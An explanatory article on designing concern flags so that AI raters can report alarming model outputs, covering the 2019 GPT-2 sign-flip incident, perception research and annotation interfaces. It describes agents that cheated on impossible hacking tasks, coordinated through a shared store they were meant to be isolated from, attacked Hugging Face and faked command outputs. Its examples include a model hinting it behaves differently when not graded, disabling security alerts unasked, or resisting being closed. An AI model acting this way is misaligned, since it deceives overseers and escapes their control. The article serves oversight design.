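# Concern flags in AI annotation platforms: how raters can report unexpected model behavior

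## How raters judge model outputs and where a concern flag fits

A concern flag is a rater's report to the developer that an AI output contains something alarming or out of character that the scoring instructions have no place for. Raters, also called annotators, labelers or data workers, are people paid to judge AI outputs. AI developers rely on many thousands of them, and their scores help to train language models and compare versions of a model. Raters work from a rubric, the written criteria and answer options for judging an output, which covers only what its writers expected. When a model does something else, a rater may be the first person to see it and may have no way to tell anyone.

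### The sign flip of 2019

An OpenAI training run shows how this can happen. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful tone. Raters read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to pick it, however positive it was.

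From these judgments the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives any continuation a number predicting how well raters would like it. GPT-2 then went through reinforcement learning, in which it generated continuations and the training program adjusted it so that high-scoring ones became more likely. Without a brake, this process drifts into gibberish that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for text that the original GPT-2 would have been unlikely to write. Training pushed up the quantity

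$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where *x* is the passage, *y* the continuation, *r* the reward model's score, *π* the model in training, *ρ* the original model and *β* the weight of the penalty.

Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. If the change had simply negated all of *R*, training would have pushed GPT-2 toward text that raters dislike and also away from ordinary English, and the result would have been incoherent. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two flips cancelled for that term, so the penalty still held the model to natural language, while the score *r* stayed upside down:

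$$R_{\text{bug}}(x,y) = -r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

OpenAI did not say which line of code was at fault. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, suggests that the cause was a single deleted minus sign in code that fed both parts of the formula. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

Training now favored fluent English with the lowest predicted rating, and raters had been instructed to give their lowest ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the passage it was continuing was innocuous. The raters had made no mistake. Every explicit continuation they marked down made the reward model better at recognizing explicit text. Because the sign was reversed, a better reward model steered GPT-2 toward such text more reliably, so more careful labeling would have made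 the problem worse.

Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the program ran and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They thought a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt an assembly line, could have prevented it "by allowing any labeler to stop a problematic training process".

That remedy assumes that raters were reading the run's outputs while it was still going. The team did have a setup for this, which they called online data collection. The program sent fresh samples to raters throughout training, kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them, and periodically retrained the reward model on their answers. OpenAI's post on the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the typical delay between generating a sample and getting its label as about 30 minutes.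 If the faulty run used this setup, raters had evidence of the problem on their screens within the hour, but no researcher heard of it until the run was over.

The answer format is part of the reason. In a four-way comparison, a rater's answer is one number, the position of the best option, and the rater has to pick one even when all four continuations are obscene. Four obscene continuations and four harmless ones can therefore leave identical records. The formula that fits the reward model to these picks depends only on the differences between the scores the model gives the four continuations, so adding the same amount to each score changes nothing. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which could have shown that all the continuations had become bad, and the paper's account of the incident does mention "very low ratings". But those ratings tended to drift over a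 training run because raters adjusted to whatever the model was producing. In both versions the answers went to a program, and the people who could have recognized them as a warning were asleep.

### From prompt to submitted score

In some rating tasks, annotators score each response separately. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small language models, had annotators read the prompt, consider each response on its own, set a slider for each dimension of quality, then check and save their ratings. Each item takes two to five minutes. Annotators who were unsure were supposed to use their best judgment based on the guidelines. In other tasks, raters compare two responses. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common format is a scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers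 may keep only which response won, even when raters also recorded how strongly they preferred it.

Rubrics further limit what raters record, usually for good reasons. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators read a user's request together with the model's response but scored only the response's safety, on a ten-point scale, by whether it would materially help someone do harm. Refusals and irrelevant answers scored 1 or 2. This is a sensible way to measure safety, but a disturbing response with no bearing on the request would also score 1 or 2, like a polite refusal.

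Developers use the submitted scores either to train a model or only to evaluate one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps: raters rank outputs, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output, the combined rankings produce a reward model, and the reward model guides the fine-tuning. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly. For evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, compared finished models by asking three raters to choose and taking the majority choice. If only one of the three was alarmed by an output, the majority choice would not show it.

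A worried rater could try to protest by giving the lowest score to a response that meets every criterion. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) suggests how such a protest might look to people analyzing the labels. The researchers inferred each annotator's unwritten rules from their labels and compared them with rules inferred from the reference answers. Some annotators had marked exchanges as unsafe because the user behaved harmfully, even though the model responded safely. The researchers attributed this to a misreading of the task. Other annotators had objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing. The reference answers counted these responses as safe, but the researchers acknowledged that the objection was reasonable because the policy was ambiguous.

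It took a special analysis to tell those cases apart, and ordinary quality control is much cruder. Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI's raters in 2019, mixed benchmark items with known answers into the work and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. Honest disagreement was also common. Even the researchers who wrote the 2019 paper agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on which of four options was best. A protest score therefore looks like noise or the work of a poor rater.

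### From rater to developer

Most raters work through a vendor, which recruits, pays and manages them, rather than directly for the company whose model they judge. bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen that supply companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reposts a Guardian report that Google hires raters through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, and has also used Accenture and Appen. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a 404 Media report that OpenAI has "thousands and thousands of contractors" improving its models.

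The case of Katya, a former journalist who worked for Mercor, shows how far this chain can separate a rater from a developer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes her work under a pseudonym. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for a good answer. Other workers then reviewed what they wrote. Managers called the customer "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation. In her next project, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users on points such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. If one of those conversations had alarmed her, she might not have known which company to write to.

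Raters' remarks can also be slow to reach the developer. In Lambert's account, buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, typically for six weeks. A remark sent with the data may be days old when it arrives, whereas a label in 2019 took half an hour. It also goes to the team training the model, which is mostly watching whether the new data improves it. The people who can investigate the model's behavior and act on what they find may be on a separate safety team.

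Raters are still well placed to notice unexpected behavior early. Developers want judgments on the model they are currently training, so they send raters outputs from a recent checkpoint, a saved version of that model. The public may not see that version for months, if at all.

### Four messages about one output

Suppose a user asks a model to shorten a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died. The rubric covers tone and how well the response follows the instructions. The user attached the original letter, but the attachment does not load on the rater's screen. The response is a short, warm letter followed by two sentences stating that this answer is being graded and that answers will be different once the grading stops. A rater might want to send any of four messages about this case.

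| Message | What the rater might write | Subject | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | "Tone 5 out of 5, instructions 4 out of 5." | The quality of the response | The team that trains or evaluates the model |
| Report of a broken task | "The attachment is missing, so I can't check what the response left out." | The task | Whoever built the task |
| Report of personal distress | "My own father died last month. Please give me other work this week." | The rater | The vendor's manager or support staff |
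| Concern flag | "After the letter come two sentences claiming that answers will change once the grading stops. Nothing in the prompt asked for this." | The model | The safety team |

The rater scores the output honestly, but the score doesn't reveal the last two sentences. At most, the rater takes off a point because those sentences were not part of the request, and a developer who sees the 4 would assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

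*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides broken tasks into ambiguous ones, where the instructions do not settle what the answer should be, and impossible ones, where the data do not settle it. The missing attachment makes part of this task impossible. The remedy is to repair or remove the item, and the model does not need investigating.

Reports of distress need a separate path because distress is a poor guide to whether the model has misbehaved. Safety benchmarks deliberately include hateful and disturbing material, so a rater can be badly shaken by a response that is exactly what the researchers expected to collect. The two sentences under the condolence letter, however, might not upset a rater at all. Distressed raters still need help. The Guardian report describes a rater of Google's AI products whose quota of ten-minute tasks led to anxiety and panic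 attacks, and whose employer provided no mental health support. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists the absence of mental health protections among their working conditions. A report of distress is a request for help for a person, and it may contain private facts that the developer has no business reading.

A single "report a problem" button would mix the last three messages together, and the safety team would probably spend most of its time on reports of missing attachments. Without any such button, raters are left with skipping, or declining the task. The developer can't learn anything about the output from a skip alone, since the rater may have been tired, unqualified or frightened by what was on the screen.

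### The evidence on concern flags

Researchers have published very little about concern flags in rating work. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and adds that the effects of small interface changes are not well studied. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers experienced in annotation projects, note that many papers do not describe their annotation process. Their map of the decisions such projects face includes whether to ask annotators for feedback as an open question. Ziegler and colleagues suggested the Andon cord after the fact and did not report testing it. Public figures are hard to find on how many alarming outputs raters notice or how many of their reports turn out to be right.

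Most of the evidence therefore has to come from settings where people have long reported problems to someone above them: factory lines with stop cords, aviation, hospitals, computer security teams, and online platforms that let users flag content. These systems have records of why people keep quiet and how many reports are false alarms. But they differ from rating work in important ways. A nurse or pilot knows what a normal day looks like, can talk to colleagues who saw the same thing, and usually still has the job when a response to the report arrives. A rater may see a model for only a few minutes at a time, under a confidentiality clause, on a project that ends by the end of the week.

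## What to ask raters to flag and what they can notice

A developer has to decide what to ask raters to flag before it chooses a button or a form. "Unexpected behavior" is a useful term for people designing a reporting channel, but it is a poor instruction for raters, because someone who has seen twenty outputs of a model has little idea what to expect from it. The developer could give raters a narrow list of behaviors, ask an open question such as "Did anything here surprise or worry you?", or combine the two with a list that ends in "or anything else the model does that worries you".

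### Lists and open questions

A narrow list might ask raters to flag any response in which the model threatens the user, says it is being tested or tries to get around a restriction. Raters can apply such a list quickly and will probably agree with each other about the same output. But the list only covers problems its writers foresaw. If OpenAI's researchers had written one in 2019, they might well have left out obscenity, since the scoring instructions already dealt with it.

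An open question lets raters report problems that nobody foresaw, but it also draws many other comments. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, and gave them an optional comment box. They left 5,372 comments, on 16.8% of the items they rated. Many comments went beyond the fixed categories. Some annotators described images as scary, sad, funny, beautiful or "just odd", and annotators expressed confusion in 168 comments. Some treated a distorted face as a technical flaw, while others took it as a sign of pain or harm.

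The researchers chose prompts designed to provoke bad images, so ordinary rating work would probably produce fewer comments. The mix of comments is still a reason to be careful with the word "surprise", which covers a blurry hand as well as a threat. Asking about "worry" can lead raters to describe their feelings when the safety team needs to know what the model did, so "Did the model do anything that worried you?" is better than "Did anything here worry you?"

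Naming the model also helps raters separate its behavior from the user's request. Wang and colleagues told annotators to concentrate on the image, but many judged the request as well. One wrote that the image was not harmful but "the prompt definitely is. Yikes". Such remarks may be accurate but give the developer no cause for alarm about the model, as with the annotators who marked safe responses as unsafe because of the user's behavior.

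Radiology offers some evidence on how specific a request should be. A radiologist who examines a scan for pneumonia is also expected to report other problems, called incidental findings, such as a nodule that may be cancer. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how clinicians read scans, radiologists typically find these through training rather than by chance. They know what they are looking for, and some have search strategies for problems outside the main question. A rater asked to report anything odd has no such training.

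Psychologists have simulated the problem in the laboratory. Volunteers memorized three specific pictures, such as one particular mug, and three broad categories, such as animals, and then searched displays for any of them. In an early version in which the category targets were rare, volunteers missed about 37% of them but only 4% of the specific pictures. Later experiments tested ways to reduce the misses. Regularly reminding volunteers of the categories didn't help, and neither did asking for a separate answer about the categories on every display. Making volunteers confirm whether each target was present, one by one, did help, but it slowed them down considerably.

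Searching pictures for animals is very different from reading a chatbot's reply, but the results suggest that a banner reminding raters to report anything unusual would achieve little, and that even an open question after every task might not be enough. A checklist with a yes-or-no question for each behavior might work better for the behaviors it lists. On a task that takes two to five minutes, however, half a dozen extra questions would be expensive, so a developer could reserve the checklist for a small sample of tasks.

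For everyday work, the best choice seems to be a short list of behaviors to flag, with an open invitation to report anything else. The list gives raters something definite to look for and shows how serious a problem should be to report. The invitation covers what the list's writers missed. Raters may treat the listed behaviors as the only ones that count, so the invitation has to be as prominent as the list. No published experiment appears to compare these wordings in AI rating work, but a developer could run one cheaply by giving different versions to different groups of raters.

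### Overlooking what is in plain sight

Even a well-worded request depends on raters noticing the behavior. People who concentrate on one task often fail to see something else in front of them, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The best-known demonstration in radiology, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, is Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013). Radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for abnormalities, and about 83% failed to detect a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had inserted.

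Raters who follow a rubric are in a similar position. Someone checking whether a response has the right tone, follows the instructions and stays under 200 words is looking for specific things, and being good at finding them may not help the rater notice anything else. But the comparison is weak in two respects. Raters read text, usually from beginning to end, whereas radiologists scan images for small shapes. Nobody had asked the radiologists to report anything strange, while a rater with a concern flag has at least heard that strange things may happen.

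Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, tested the effect with written text. They gave 90 physicians four radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one, and asked them to describe any abnormalities, grade how serious they were and propose a next step. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, in the middle of a passage about bones. Three quarters of the first group mentioned the misplaced sentence, compared with 22% of the second.

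This result is closer to rating work, and it suggests which behaviors raters will overlook. Almost anyone would notice an obscene continuation of an innocent passage, as with the television quotation. If a chatbot calmly mentions, in its usual style, that it has also changed a setting the user did not mention, the case is more like the eye examination because the sentence sounds like the text around it. The examples in an instruction should therefore include behavior that is easy to miss, since raters need the least help noticing lurid output.

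The experiment may understate how many physicians noticed the sentence, because Kates and colleagues counted only those who mentioned it. But noticing it rarely led to a report. Of the 43 who marked the sentence, only one proposed contacting the radiology department, even though the form asked for a next step. One physician took it for a typo, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" and drew a smiley face. A rater may likewise take an alarming sentence for a glitch or a joke. The instruction should tell raters to flag such a sentence even if they suspect it means nothing.

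Warning raters about inattentional blindness is unlikely to prevent it, because earlier research that Kates and colleagues cite found that knowing about it does not protect people from it. Telling raters what to look for may help more. In pilot testing, people who helped with the study read the reports without knowing about the inserted text. When the researchers then asked them to look for it, they found it readily.

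### Why rare outputs are easy to miss

Most of a rater's tasks will contain nothing worth flagging, and people are worse at finding things when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern, including in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and weapons in baggage.

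People may miss rare targets partly out of haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who almost always answer "absent" begin to do so too quickly. Volunteers who were allowed to correct their previous answer caught many of these mistakes. This suggests that a rating platform should let raters go back and flag a task they have already submitted.

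The effect also appears in hospitals, where haste at the keyboard is a less likely explanation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as one set, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the later session.

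Detection can fall much further when a target is even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players had to find 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

These percentages do not apply directly to raters. The volunteers, players and radiologists all knew what they were looking for, and finding it was their main job. Raters have a different main job and often cannot know what form a problem will take, so they should miss more. But they spend minutes reading each response, and a strange sentence in a short answer is easier to find than a tool in a heap of overlapping photographs. A developer could get its own figure only by seeding ordinary tasks with outputs known to be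 alarming. Until it does, it should not take a lack of flags as evidence that a model behaved well.

Rarity also changes how readily people report doubtful cases. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people searching for rare targets typically find fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they require stronger evidence before reporting one. Cox contrasts this with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category to include milder cases as clear ones become rare. Raters could drift either way over a long project. Some might dismiss a borderline threat after a thousand harmless tasks, while others might start flagging mere rudeness. Fixed examples in the instructions give raters a constant standard for comparison.

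### A draft instruction

An instruction that follows from this evidence could be short enough to read before the first task and keep open beside the later ones:

> Score every response by the rubric. Separately, flag a response if the model does something alarming or out of character that the rubric gives you no way to record, such as threatening or deceiving the user, claiming that someone is testing it, or taking an action that nobody asked for. Flag anything else the model does that worries you, even if it is nothing like these examples. One occurrence is enough, and you do not need to be sure. For example, flag a response if the model gives good advice about a slow computer but mentions that it has also switched off the security alerts. Flag it too if the model gives a pancake recipe and then asks the user not to close the window because it does not want to stop. Do not flag a wrong year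 for a battle; score it under accuracy. If a user asks for a horror story and the murderer in it threatens his victim, do not flag the threat; score the story as usual.

The computer example is deliberately subtle. The advice is good, and a rater thinking only about the rubric could easily miss the sentence about security alerts because it sounds helpful. The horror story is frightening, but it is what the user asked for. The wrong date is an ordinary mistake, and reports of such mistakes would otherwise fill the channel.

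Each project would need its own examples, because behavior that is unexpected in one project can be intended in another. If researchers have told a model to play a manipulative salesman, raters need to know that the manipulation is intended. Otherwise, they will flag every response or, worse, learn that alarming behavior on this platform is usually a test. If confidentiality prevents a full explanation, one sentence on what the model is allowed to do would still help.

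### What one rater can see

A rater who sees a single response can notice a threat, a strange remark or an action that does not fit the request. The rater usually cannot tell whether the behavior is typical or whether the model's claims about its own actions are true. If a chatbot writes that it has emailed the user's employer, it may have sent the email or made up the claim. Either would worry a safety team, but the rater has no way to find out which happened and should not have to.

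Comparing responses makes some oddities easier to see. If one response asks the user not to close the window and the other does not, the rater knows that nothing in the prompt required the request. Comparison doesn't help when both responses share the fault, as in 2019, when all the continuations were obscene. Raters might mistake a subtler shared fault for the model's usual style.

Patterns across many tasks are harder still for one person to detect. Suppose that a model makes a remark about being tested in one response out of 1,000, and that 1,000 raters each judge 100 randomly assigned responses. The remark will appear about 100 times in total. The chance that a given rater sees it at least once is

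$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$$

and the chance of seeing it at least twice is about 0.005. So around 95 raters would come across the remark, but only about five would come across it more than once. If raters waited until they were sure of a pattern, the developer would hear from five people at most. This is why the draft says that once is enough. The developer can recognize the pattern by putting the flags together.

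AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software, can produce transcripts too long for a rater to read in full. A rater who reads only part of a transcript may miss something the agent did but left out of its final report. Developers should tell raters how much to read, and should record how much they opened. If a rater opened a twentieth of a transcript and flagged nothing, the rest is still unchecked.

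An incident in July 2026 shows how much even a complete transcript can leave out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to OpenAI's records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there within about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

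An automated program scored these runs, so no raters missed the behavior. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that other agents could learn from the results, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. Raters who saw only final answers would have had little evidence of this, because such a run would have looked like an ordinary failure.

The full transcripts contained better clues. One agent's reasoning included the words "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A rater who reached that line would have had strong reason to flag it if someone had told them that the agents were supposed to be isolated. Without that fact, a rater could take the message board for a normal part of a team project. The flag would also have described only one agent finding a message board, not the hundreds of others using it or what they were planning.

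About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated also contained commands or results that the agents had faked. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". They found only small, obvious tests, and could not rule out having missed better fakes. Setting up the most advanced technique left visible traces in the transcript, but after that an agent could disguise what it was doing. A rater who missed the setup could easily believe the later entries.

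The investigators themselves had around 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the message board and six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A rater with one transcript can't reasonably be expected to reconstruct such an event. Developers need other monitoring that looks across transcripts, and a rater's flag can at best give that monitoring a place to start.

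Raters should be asked to flag misconduct by other AI systems as well as by the model being judged. The LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* includes an agent that decided not to take part and described another agent's uploads as malicious in its reasoning. By most rubrics this agent behaved well, so a rater asked only about its conduct would have had nothing to report. For agent transcripts, the instruction should therefore add this line: "Also flag signs that another AI system is doing something it should not."

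### Distress and illegal or private content

The comments that Wang and colleagues collected show how easily raters can use the same comment field to express distress and to judge safety. Terms for fear appeared 233 times. Nearly half concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that annotators had marked as not harmful. A safety team reading such comments would have to guess whether "disturbing" described a fault in the image or the rater's own state.

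Raters in distress also need someone to hear about it in time. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks involving sensitive material for crowdworkers. These designers often inferred that a task had harmed workers only after the work was done, from indirect signals. Workers have limited channels for commenting on tasks. An option labeled "This is affecting me and I need a break or different work" would give the person managing the work a direct signal. Raters should be able to choose it without giving an explanation and still file a concern flag about the same output.

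Illegal content needs its own option because an ordinary flag makes copies of the output, which may go to the vendor, then a reviewer and then the safety team. Each copy of a sexual image of a child could cause further harm and possibly be an offense, since many countries restrict who may possess or share such material. The option should hide the item at once, tell the rater not to copy it or describe it in detail, and alert the few people the developer has authorized to handle it.

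Private content raises a milder version of the same problem. A conversation with a real user may contain a medical record or a home address, and a worried rater might paste it into a comment to explain the concern. A flag labeled "This contains someone's private information" should restrict access to the item without asking the rater to repeat anything. An address typed by the user is a data-handling problem for the developer, but if the model produced a stranger's address without being asked, the rater should also file a concern flag, and the safety team should receive that flag with the address masked.

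## Choosing between comment fields, categories and buttons

The control that raters use to report a concern determines how long the report takes and how much the developer learns from it. In the response about the slow computer, for example, the model mentions switching off the security alerts. A button shows the developer which response caused concern. A category such as "took an action nobody asked for" shows roughly what went wrong. A comment can point to the exact sentence, but the rater has to stop to write one.

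### Six controls compared

A developer could offer any of the six controls below, alone or together. The times are rough estimates because published timings for rating work are hard to find.

| Control | Rater's time | What the developer learns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional comment | Nothing if left empty, 20 to 60 seconds if used | What the rater saw, in the rater's own words | Many raters never write one, and concerns get mixed up with other remarks |
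| Required comment | 10 to 30 seconds on every task | A remark about every response | Raters fill the box with "fine" or "n/a" |
| Category list | 5 to 10 seconds when used | The type of problem, in a form that is easy to count | Raters pick the nearest category, or give up if none fits |
| One-click flag with a later note | 1 or 2 seconds, plus 20 to 60 for the note | Which response caused concern, and often why | Raters click by accident or never add the note |
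| End-of-session question | About 10 seconds per session | Second thoughts, and a clear "no" from raters who saw nothing | Raters forget which task it was, and the report comes late |
| Discussion channel | Several minutes per conversation | Whether other raters saw the same thing | Raters talk each other out of a concern, or nobody with authority reads it |

Required comments take the most time. Suppose one response in 1,000 is alarming and each comment takes 15 seconds. Raters would spend more than four hours on comments per 1,000 responses, only one of them alarming. If they instead had a flag and used it on one task in 100, for a minute each time, they would spend ten minutes.

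A required comment makes every rater pause over every response, but the picture-search experiments suggest the pause may achieve little. A rater who has to write hundreds of comments a week also has good reason to type "fine" each time or paste text from a chatbot.

### What raters write in an optional box

The image study by Wang and colleagues describes in the most detail how raters use an optional comment box. The researchers recruited 637 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each annotator judged about 50 of 1,000 pairs, each made up of a user's request and the image an AI had made from it. They rated how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it, then chose reasons from a list. The last question invited any other comments, including anything their earlier answers had not covered.

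Annotators used this box unevenly. A third of them (213) left no comments, while 90 (14%) left more than 20. Those 90 must have written at least 1,890 of the 5,372 comments, or over a third.

The study could afford this unevenness because about 32 people judged each image, so the average image still received five comments. Ordinary rating work often relies on one to three people per response. If each of three raters had a 16.8% chance of commenting, the overall rate in the study, the chance that none of them would comment is

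$$(1 - 0.168)^3 \approx 0.58$$

The 16.8% does not predict how often raters would raise an alarm, because most of the comments explained or added to a rating. Raters might report a chatbot's threat far more often than that, and a subtle oddity far less. The uneven use of comments among raters is more likely to carry over to flags. A few raters might supply most of a project's flags while others who saw equally alarming responses supply none, so a developer can't assume that a rater who flags nothing saw nothing alarming.

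The study also shows a weakness in the usual "other" option. One of the listed reasons was that the image contained other harmful content or conflicted with other values, and its label included an instruction to explain this in the text box. Annotators commented on only 13% of the items they marked this way, compared with 20% to 23% of those they marked as stereotyped, violent or sexual. It isn't clear why they commented least where the researchers most needed an explanation. On a concern form, choosing "something else" should therefore open a text field beside it.

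Many of the comments raised concerns that the three main categories did not cover, so checkboxes alone would have missed them. Some annotators worried that a child hanging from a rail or roof might fall. Others objected that an image did not match the request. When a user had asked for red paint over a sleeping man, 28 annotators marked the image as violent, but some explained that the paint looked like blood only because the context was missing.

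Categories can also hide how much raters disagree about what they see. For an image of a secretary sitting on a table, annotators chose "sexual" 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times. Wang and colleagues noticed that nudity tended to crowd out other concerns. A developer should therefore let raters choose several categories for one flag and use the categories only for initial sorting, since they are a poor description of what happened.

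### Asking what happened

There is a case against asking raters to explain themselves at all. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* argues that collecting reasons makes annotation much more expensive and that the reasons may be wrong. Drawing on earlier work in psychology, it says that people often cannot tell how they reached a decision, so they make up a plausible explanation afterwards. It adds that written explanations are hard to compare across annotators.

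To infer annotators' rules from their labels, the researchers had a language model list the safety-related words and phrases in a dataset of harmful exchanges. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program then marked which concepts were present in each new text, and a simple statistical model learned which of them led a particular annotator to answer "unsafe". On two datasets, these models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of the labels given by five AI annotators, without requiring extra work from anyone.

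This method cannot replace a concern flag. It would detect the two sentences about grading that appear below the condolence letter only if someone had already put such remarks on the list of concepts and the sentences changed the rater's label. If the rater gives the letter full marks for tone, the model can't learn about the remarks from that label.

The doubts about stated reasons also apply less to a flag. Nobody can check a rater's explanation of why they gave a response a 3, because it describes the rater's own thinking. A flag describes what the model did, so a reviewer can check it against the response. If a rater writes that the model said it had switched off the security alerts, a reviewer can confirm in seconds that the model said so.

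Raters can still misread what they see, like the annotator who took a distorted face for a sign of pain. The developer should keep the full output with the rater's note and let raters highlight the passage they mean. Asking why something worries them can also help, for instance when a rater recognizes a veiled threat in a dialect that the reviewer does not speak, but that question should be optional and come second.

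### Fixed fields and today's annotation tools

OpenAI's interface for training InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions, relied heavily on fixed fields. About 40 contractors used it, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For each response, a contractor gave a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The contractor then ranked all the responses to the same prompt. The two main buttons at the top of the screen were "Submit" and "Skip", and the researchers told contractors to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

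Fixed fields take longer to fill in than they seem to. A published screenshot of the interface Ouyang and colleagues used shows eight yes-or-no questions beside one response. Contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so completing all eight questions for each response would take 32 to 72 answers. For rare behaviors, almost all of those answers would be "no". Ouyang and colleagues found that several of the behaviors they asked about occurred too rarely to show a statistically significant difference between models.

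None of the 11 yes-or-no fields was for alarming behavior that the researchers had not foreseen. A contractor who saw the remark about grading could perhaps have marked the response as "inappropriate for customer assistant", but this would have grouped it with every other reply that is out of place in customer service.

At first, Ouyang and colleagues also asked whether a response was "potentially harmful". They replaced this question with narrower ones about what the response contained, because contractors had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. A concern form could easily have the same problem. Raters can report that a model claimed to have switched off the alerts, but they can't know whether this could cause damage, so they would have to guess if the form asked them to estimate the danger. Ouyang and colleagues also changed their fields during the project, so not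 every prompt had an answer for every field. A developer that adds a category halfway through should record the version of the form with each flag, because otherwise a new category might be mistaken for a new behavior.

Today's annotation tools give raters more room to write, but their documentation mostly describes ways to ask for help with a task. According to Scale AI's undated guide *Commenting & Communication*, annotators can right-click on an image or video to leave a comment for the project's administrators or reviewers, then finish or skip the task. When the guide was written, comments were enabled only for images, videos and documents, so people rating a chatbot's replies may not have had them.

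Label Studio, another annotation tool, has a comments panel only in its Enterprise version, according to Label Studio's *Using the labeling interface*. HumanSignal, which makes the tool, lets customers require comments after certain actions and shows how many comments are unresolved. As a compromise, a developer could require a comment in certain cases and leave most tasks without one. Requiring one for every flag would be a mistake, because a rater in a hurry might then not flag at all.

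HumanSignal's *Using the labeling workspace*, a guide for contractors, describes a comments panel at the side of the screen and recommends keyboard shortcuts for faster work, such as Ctrl + Enter to submit. If submitting a score takes one shortcut and reporting a concern means opening a panel and typing, the layout encourages raters to move on without reporting. A concern flag should have its own shortcut and a place next to the submit button.

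Encord's documentation lists "Skip or Submit" as one part of the annotator's screen, and an alarmed rater with only these two options may well skip. In Label Studio, a skipped task leaves the rater's queue and goes to another annotator, according to HumanSignal's *Skipping tasks*. If everyone skips it, it remains incomplete, and managers can find skipped tasks in a column headed "Cancelled". An alarming response could therefore pass from rater to rater without anyone saying what was wrong. Customers can also switch off skipping for a project or a single task, according to the same document, and the rater then has to submit a score or leave the work.

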